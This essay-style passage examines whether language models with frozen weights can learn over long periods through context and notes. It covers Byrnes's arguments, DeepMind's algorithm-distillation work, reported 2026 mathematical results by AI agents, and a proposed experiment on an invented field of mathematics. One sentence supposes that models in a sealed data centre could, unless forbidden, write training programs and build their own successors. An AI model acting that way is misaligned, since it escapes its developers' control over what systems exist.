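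Scoring predictions alone can also mislead testers, because a flexible formula can fit the data without capturing what causes the motion. Testers could check for this by changing the world after the model has submitted its law. For example, they could remove half of the invisible particles, or move them all to one side, and tell the model what they had done. Only a program that represented those particles, rather than just fitting a curve to the old paths, could take the change into account. This test would work even if people couldn't understand the model's concepts, as long as its program had some way of taking the change as input.

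## Can context and notes replace weight updates over long periods?

The longest tests in invented worlds gave a model 24 hours, but a scientist may spend decades on one subject. An expert's ability to use a new idea depends on ideas learned years earlier. Developers could try to let a model learn over decades by extending its context window and letting it keep a large collection of notes. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that this can't work, however long the window becomes.

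### A sealed data centre and an unreadable textbook

Amodei describes the AI he expects as a "country of geniuses in a data center". Byrnes imagines sealing a real country of geniuses off from the outside world for the equivalent of 100 years, with a virtual world to live in. By the end, they would have developed whole new sciences and schools of philosophy. Byrnes expects nothing comparable from language models with frozen weights.

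Another of Byrnes's thought experiments replaces the century with a single step, in which someone puts a textbook of a wholly new science into a model's context and leaves the weights unchanged. Could the model understand the science, criticise it and build on it? Byrnes answers "absolutely not". In a more concrete version, a developer removes from the training data linear algebra, the mathematics of grids of numbers called matrices, and everything that depends on it, then gives the trained model the textbooks. A reader can't understand a sentence about eigenvectors without understanding matrix multiplication, which requires knowing what a matrix is. To a reader with none of these concepts, each sentence connects one meaningless word to another. A human student starts in the same position, but after some weeks the sentences make sense, because the student's brain has changed.

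Nobody has run this experiment, so it illustrates Byrnes's view without being evidence for it. The argument behind it has three premises:

1. Open-ended learning builds new concepts on earlier new concepts. Remembering a customer's preferences only takes information. A 15-year-old who becomes a world expert by 35 has acquired new ways of thinking, and the later ones depend on the earlier ones.
2. A frozen transformer can express only what its fixed weights allow. Within one pass, information moves up through the layers and never back down, so a longer text gives the network more to read but no more layers in which to build one idea on another.
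3. Training on the products of learning does not install the learning process. A model can learn to write like an expert without learning how a person becomes one.

Byrnes concludes that longer context can't replace years of weight changes, but doesn't rule out some learning in context. In von Oswald's networks, each layer could carry out one step of gradient descent, and Byrnes accepts that a frozen model might reproduce what a person learns in a minute.

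### Does imitating a learner produce a learner?

Byrnes illustrates the third premise with a program that learns the video game Breakout by reinforcement learning, starting from random weights and improving over a million steps. A developer trains a transformer on the whole process to predict the program's next move, then freezes the transformer's weights. Byrnes doubts that the frozen transformer would keep improving over the next 10 million moves until it played better than anything in its training data. An ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power could work out the program's learning algorithm and run it, but training a transformer only finds the closest match among the functions that a transformer can compute.

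Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind had tried something very similar in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022). They trained a separate reinforcement-learning program on each task and recorded its full history, from first attempts to skilled play. They then trained a transformer to predict each action from a stretch of history that covered several attempts. When they froze the transformer's weights and gave it new tasks, its play improved as its own history grew. It needed less experience to improve than the programs it had learned from.

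However, the new tasks were very close to the old ones. In *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, Sam Marks looks at one of the environments, a dark room of 9 by 9 squares with a hidden goal. A new task differs only in which square holds the goal. The player can wander until it finds the goal, then return to that square in later attempts. A transformer that had learned this rule would improve in context without having learned a general method of learning.

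Laskin's team also found that a transformer trained only on expert play did badly. But experts always reach the goal, so its training data contained no failures and it could not learn to respond to them. Marks inferred the simple rule from the set-up without looking inside the network, so the transformer may have learned something more general. Marks would be much more convinced if a transformer trained on the dark room learned in context to collect keys and unlock boxes.

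Byrnes proposes a different check, in which researchers would cut off the recorded histories while the programs are still mediocre, say at a score of 40 out of 100, and see whether the transformer gets past 40. It should do so if it has learned how to improve, but should stop near the best play it has seen if it has only learned good moves. Byrnes looked at three papers on this kind of training and found no such result.

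Besides imitation, though, current language models also learn through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving problems and, in long tasks, can reward them for learning along the way. The frozen models that mastered the ARC-AGI-3 games had evidently acquired some general way of exploring. When a reader raised reinforcement learning, Byrnes admitted that he had conflated several claims and made a broader one, that no kind of training can make a frozen network reproduce millions of steps of another learning algorithm. That claim depends much more on what a frozen network can compute than on how it was trained.

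### Notes, programs and understanding

A model can spread its thinking over many passes. Each token it writes goes back in at the bottom layer, so a 100-layer network that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out up to 100,000 sequential steps. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, point out that a model that can add to its own context can in principle execute any algorithm. An agent that can also store information in files and calculate with a programming language avoids most of the practical limits on this.

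Byrnes accepts this but thinks it misses the point, because a model could carry out an algorithm without understanding it. His example is an adult from 30,000 BC who is given a database of 1,000 textbooks and asked for a cheaper version of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. One entry gives the safe energy for a pulsed laser at a certain beam diameter, but this person doesn't know what a laser is, and looking it up leads to more unknown words. Byrnes argues that a model with frozen weights is in the same position with its own notes. It reads them with the same weights that couldn't make sense of the textbooks, so it would understand the notes no better.

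Writing also loses information. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. In a network that uses 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each per token at every layer, the activations behind that token take up 65,536 bits per layer. Later tokens can still use those activations through attention, but only in the same layer or higher ones. The model has to write an idea out as tokens to get it from a high layer back to the bottom of the network.

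But some wordings are easier for a model to use than others. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the pair (1, 1) into (3, 3), because 2×1 + 1×1 = 3 and 1×1 + 2×1 = 3. A model that knows only arithmetic can work this out and write "this grid makes (1, 1) three times as long without turning it". That sentence describes an eigenvector in familiar terms, and the model can use it on the next pass without repeating the calculation. Some of Byrnes's critics think that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations that suit its own way of reading, and to try another when one doesn't work. A textbook's author can't do that for it. Such notes could plausibly get a model through the first few concepts of a new field, but it is much less clear that they would still work for the twentieth.

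Storage and computation also don't ensure that a model looks for the right evidence. In *DiscoverPhysics*, Opus 4.7 disregarded a measurement that pointed to invisible particles. A larger notebook would have preserved the measurement, but the model would still have had to treat it as evidence.

### When is a concept new?

People also build new concepts from old ones. For example, multiplying matrices takes only ordinary multiplication and addition. A prior of zero rules out the swapped controller only if the reasoner can't build the rule from familiar operations. The same may be true of much of a new science.

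Byrnes agrees that models can combine ideas in new ways, and thinks this explains their success at programming. On this view, a person who had read two billion lines of code might complete an eight-hour programming job without learning anything new. That may well be right, but it makes the argument hard to test, because no result could refute it if every success counts as a combination of known ideas and only failures count as evidence about new concepts.

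A more useful question is how many layers of new concepts a field has. Suppose every concept is defined by three concepts from the level below. Defining a tenth-level concept using only the terms a reader started with takes 3¹⁰ (59,049) of them, and a twentieth-level concept takes about 3.5 billion. An expert treats each concept as a single unit, so a definition at any level has only three parts. In these terms, Byrnes claims that a frozen model can't form such units by reading, or can form them for only a few levels. If it can form them for any number of levels, the argument fails.

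### How far longer context could go

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei said that broad training plus in-context learning, without further weight updates, "may just be enough" for the country of geniuses, though he acknowledged there might be gaps. One way to extend in-context learning is to lengthen the context, which he called an engineering problem rather than a research problem.

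Long contexts are hard to engineer because the computer has to store the keys and values of every token. For Llama-3-8B, that takes about 131 gigabytes per million tokens, eight times as much as the model's weights. Patel objected that context windows had grown from about 2,000 to 128,000 tokens between 2020 and 2023 but not much since, and that models get worse when the context is very long. Amodei replied that this drop in performance can happen when developers train a model on shorter contexts than they later offer to customers.

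At 30,000 words a day, a person reads and hears about 9 million tokens in six months and about 1.8 billion in a century. A context window that held six months would be only about ten times as long as those of some current models. Patel's example was a video editor who spends months learning Patel's taste and the audience's preferences. Amodei guessed that an AI would match such an editor within one to three years, partly by reading the history of earlier edits and asking questions. The job requires learning a lot of information but few concepts that nobody has written about, so Amodei could be right about the video editor even if Byrnes is right about the century.

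### Changing the weights after all

Silver and Sutton put more emphasis on where an agent's lessons come from. They expect agents to learn over years from a continuous stream of experience, with rewards that come from the world, such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels, instead of from a person's opinion of each answer. A model trained on human thought from 1,000 years ago might have explained physical events in religious terms, and one from 300 years ago in terms of Newtonian mechanics. People moved beyond both views through experiments, and Silver and Sutton think machines will have to do the same. But they note in a footnote that an agent can adapt either by updating its weights or in context, so their essay doesn't support Byrnes's view that weight updates are needed.

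Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls "continual learning" a redundant term, because people and animals never stop learning. He thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence, and that the ideas behind continual backpropagation, which resets little-used units during training, make catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The published experiments with that method used small networks and mainly tested whether a network could keep learning, so his claim about forgetting is more a prediction than a result. DeepSeek may also be prioritizing continual learning. A transcript attributed to its founder, Liang Wenfeng, calls it central to the company's research, but DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript, according to EconoTimes'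 *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026).

Andrew Lampinen, who led the tests with invented celebrities, thinks forgetting is no longer the main problem. In *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, he notes that developers already train large models in several very different stages, which wouldn't work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. He thinks models are weakest at cumulative learning. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster, but language models don't learn a new domain as efficiently as one might expect after so much training.

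Lampinen considers two possibilities. It may be enough for a system to write notes, retrieve them when needed and later train on them, in which case the main obstacles are cost and technical difficulty. Alternatively, researchers may have to remove the sharp boundary between what a model learns in context and what it learns in its weights, since brains learn on every timescale from milliseconds to a lifetime.

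Periodic training may be the most practical answer to Byrnes, and methods such as Doc-to-LoRA reduce the compute it needs, but relying on it means accepting that the weights have to change. Byrnes also doubts that a closed group of models could invent useful concepts and train them into their own weights, though he treats that as a separate question. That question matters for the sealed data centre because the models inside would have computers and, unless the rules forbade it, could write a training program and build their own successors. Byrnes's argument therefore applies to frozen models, not to everything an AI company could build. He expects somebody to invent a continual-learning system eventually, and he doesn't claim that language models can never lead to superintelligence.

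### A hundred years of work in 88 hours

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, which is about 100 years of agent time.

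The agents worked in parallel, so this is not the century that Byrnes had in mind. Ten thousand students who each study for four days don't reach the level of one who has studied for a century, even if they share their notes. The number of agents also means little by itself. The Batch's *Who's Responsible for Irresponsible AI?* (2026) compares another swarm of 1,200 agents with the roughly 1,300 processes running on its writer's laptop.

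But a model can get through much more text in 88 hours than a person can. At 110 tokens a second, the speed of Gemini 4 Neon, one agent could write about 35 million tokens in that time, or as many words as a person hears or reads in nearly two years. An agent could therefore have built up quite a long series of ideas, to the extent that its summaries and notes preserved them.

The novelty of the approach is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If the main idea came from people, the run is better evidence that agents can carry out a difficult plan than that they can come up with one.

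In October, AI models disproved the exponential time hypothesis, as AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) describes. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that one of its models found the core algorithm without human input. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Experts could hardly have found these so quickly if the result had depended on many layers of unfamiliar concepts.

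These results show that AI can produce important new knowledge within days, at least in fields that people have already developed. They make it hard to argue that combining known ideas leads only to minor discoveries. They are much weaker evidence about a sealed century, because the agents started with centuries of mathematics in their weights and worked on problems that people had already stated. The figures for agents and hours also don't show whether the weights stayed fixed.

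### An experiment that could separate the positions

Researchers could test the disagreement within weeks by inventing a field of mathematics. A program would generate 20 levels of concepts, each defined by concepts from the level below, along with a textbook and problems whose answers it can check. The researchers would have to make sure the field isn't a familiar one under new names. Because the field is artificial, they could use a current model without removing anything from its training data.

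They would then compare several copies of the model with the same total amount of computing:

- One has frozen weights, the textbook in its context, unlimited notes and a programming language, but may not train another network.
- A second has all of this, and after every two levels the researchers also train it on the textbook and on its own correct solutions.
- A third gets the same amount of training on an unrelated invented field, to show how much of any gain comes from training in general.

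With 200 new problems per level, the researchers could reliably detect a difference of about 15 percentage points. If Byrnes is right, the frozen copy should do well on the first few levels and then fail, however long it works. If context is enough, the frozen copy should still score well at level 20, given a long enough context window. If only the copy trained on the field succeeds, that would support the plan of writing notes and later training on them. If both copies fail, periodic training of this kind isn't enough either.

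Solving problems from a textbook is easier than creating a science, so in a second stage the researchers would remove the last ten levels from the textbook and let each copy develop the field by itself. They could score a copy's new concepts by how much those concepts shorten the proofs of theorems it hasn't seen. A copy could then score well without inventing the same concepts as the designers.

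Byrnes could object that an invented field is still a combination of known parts. A model trained on old text would meet that objection better, because its developers can leave a real science out of the training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) suggests a related use, showing such a model later events in its context to see how it reacts. Developers would also have to keep modern ideas out of the rest of the model's training. The chat version of talkie, the model trained on text from before 1931, learned to follow instructions with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Levine and colleagues say this inevitably gave it some modern habits.

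Experiments with Talkie hint at what training can do. With Python examples in its context, the model managed only one-line programs and small edits. After someone fine-tuned it on 100,000 records of software agents at work, it fixed an average of 20 out of 446 real software problems, or 4.5 per cent, according to *talkie-1930-coder*. Its twin, pretrained on the modern web and fine-tuned for the same kind of work, reached 5.75 per cent, as Featherless' *ricdomolm/talkie-web-coder* (2026) reports. Both scores are very low, but Talkie came close to its twin even though its pretraining data contained almost nothing about the idea of a computer.

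That fits Byrnes's view that new concepts belong in the weights. But the fine-tuned model saw far more code than the frozen one and took a different test, so the comparison can't show whether the weight updates or the extra examples mattered. To find out, researchers would have to give both versions the same examples and the same test.
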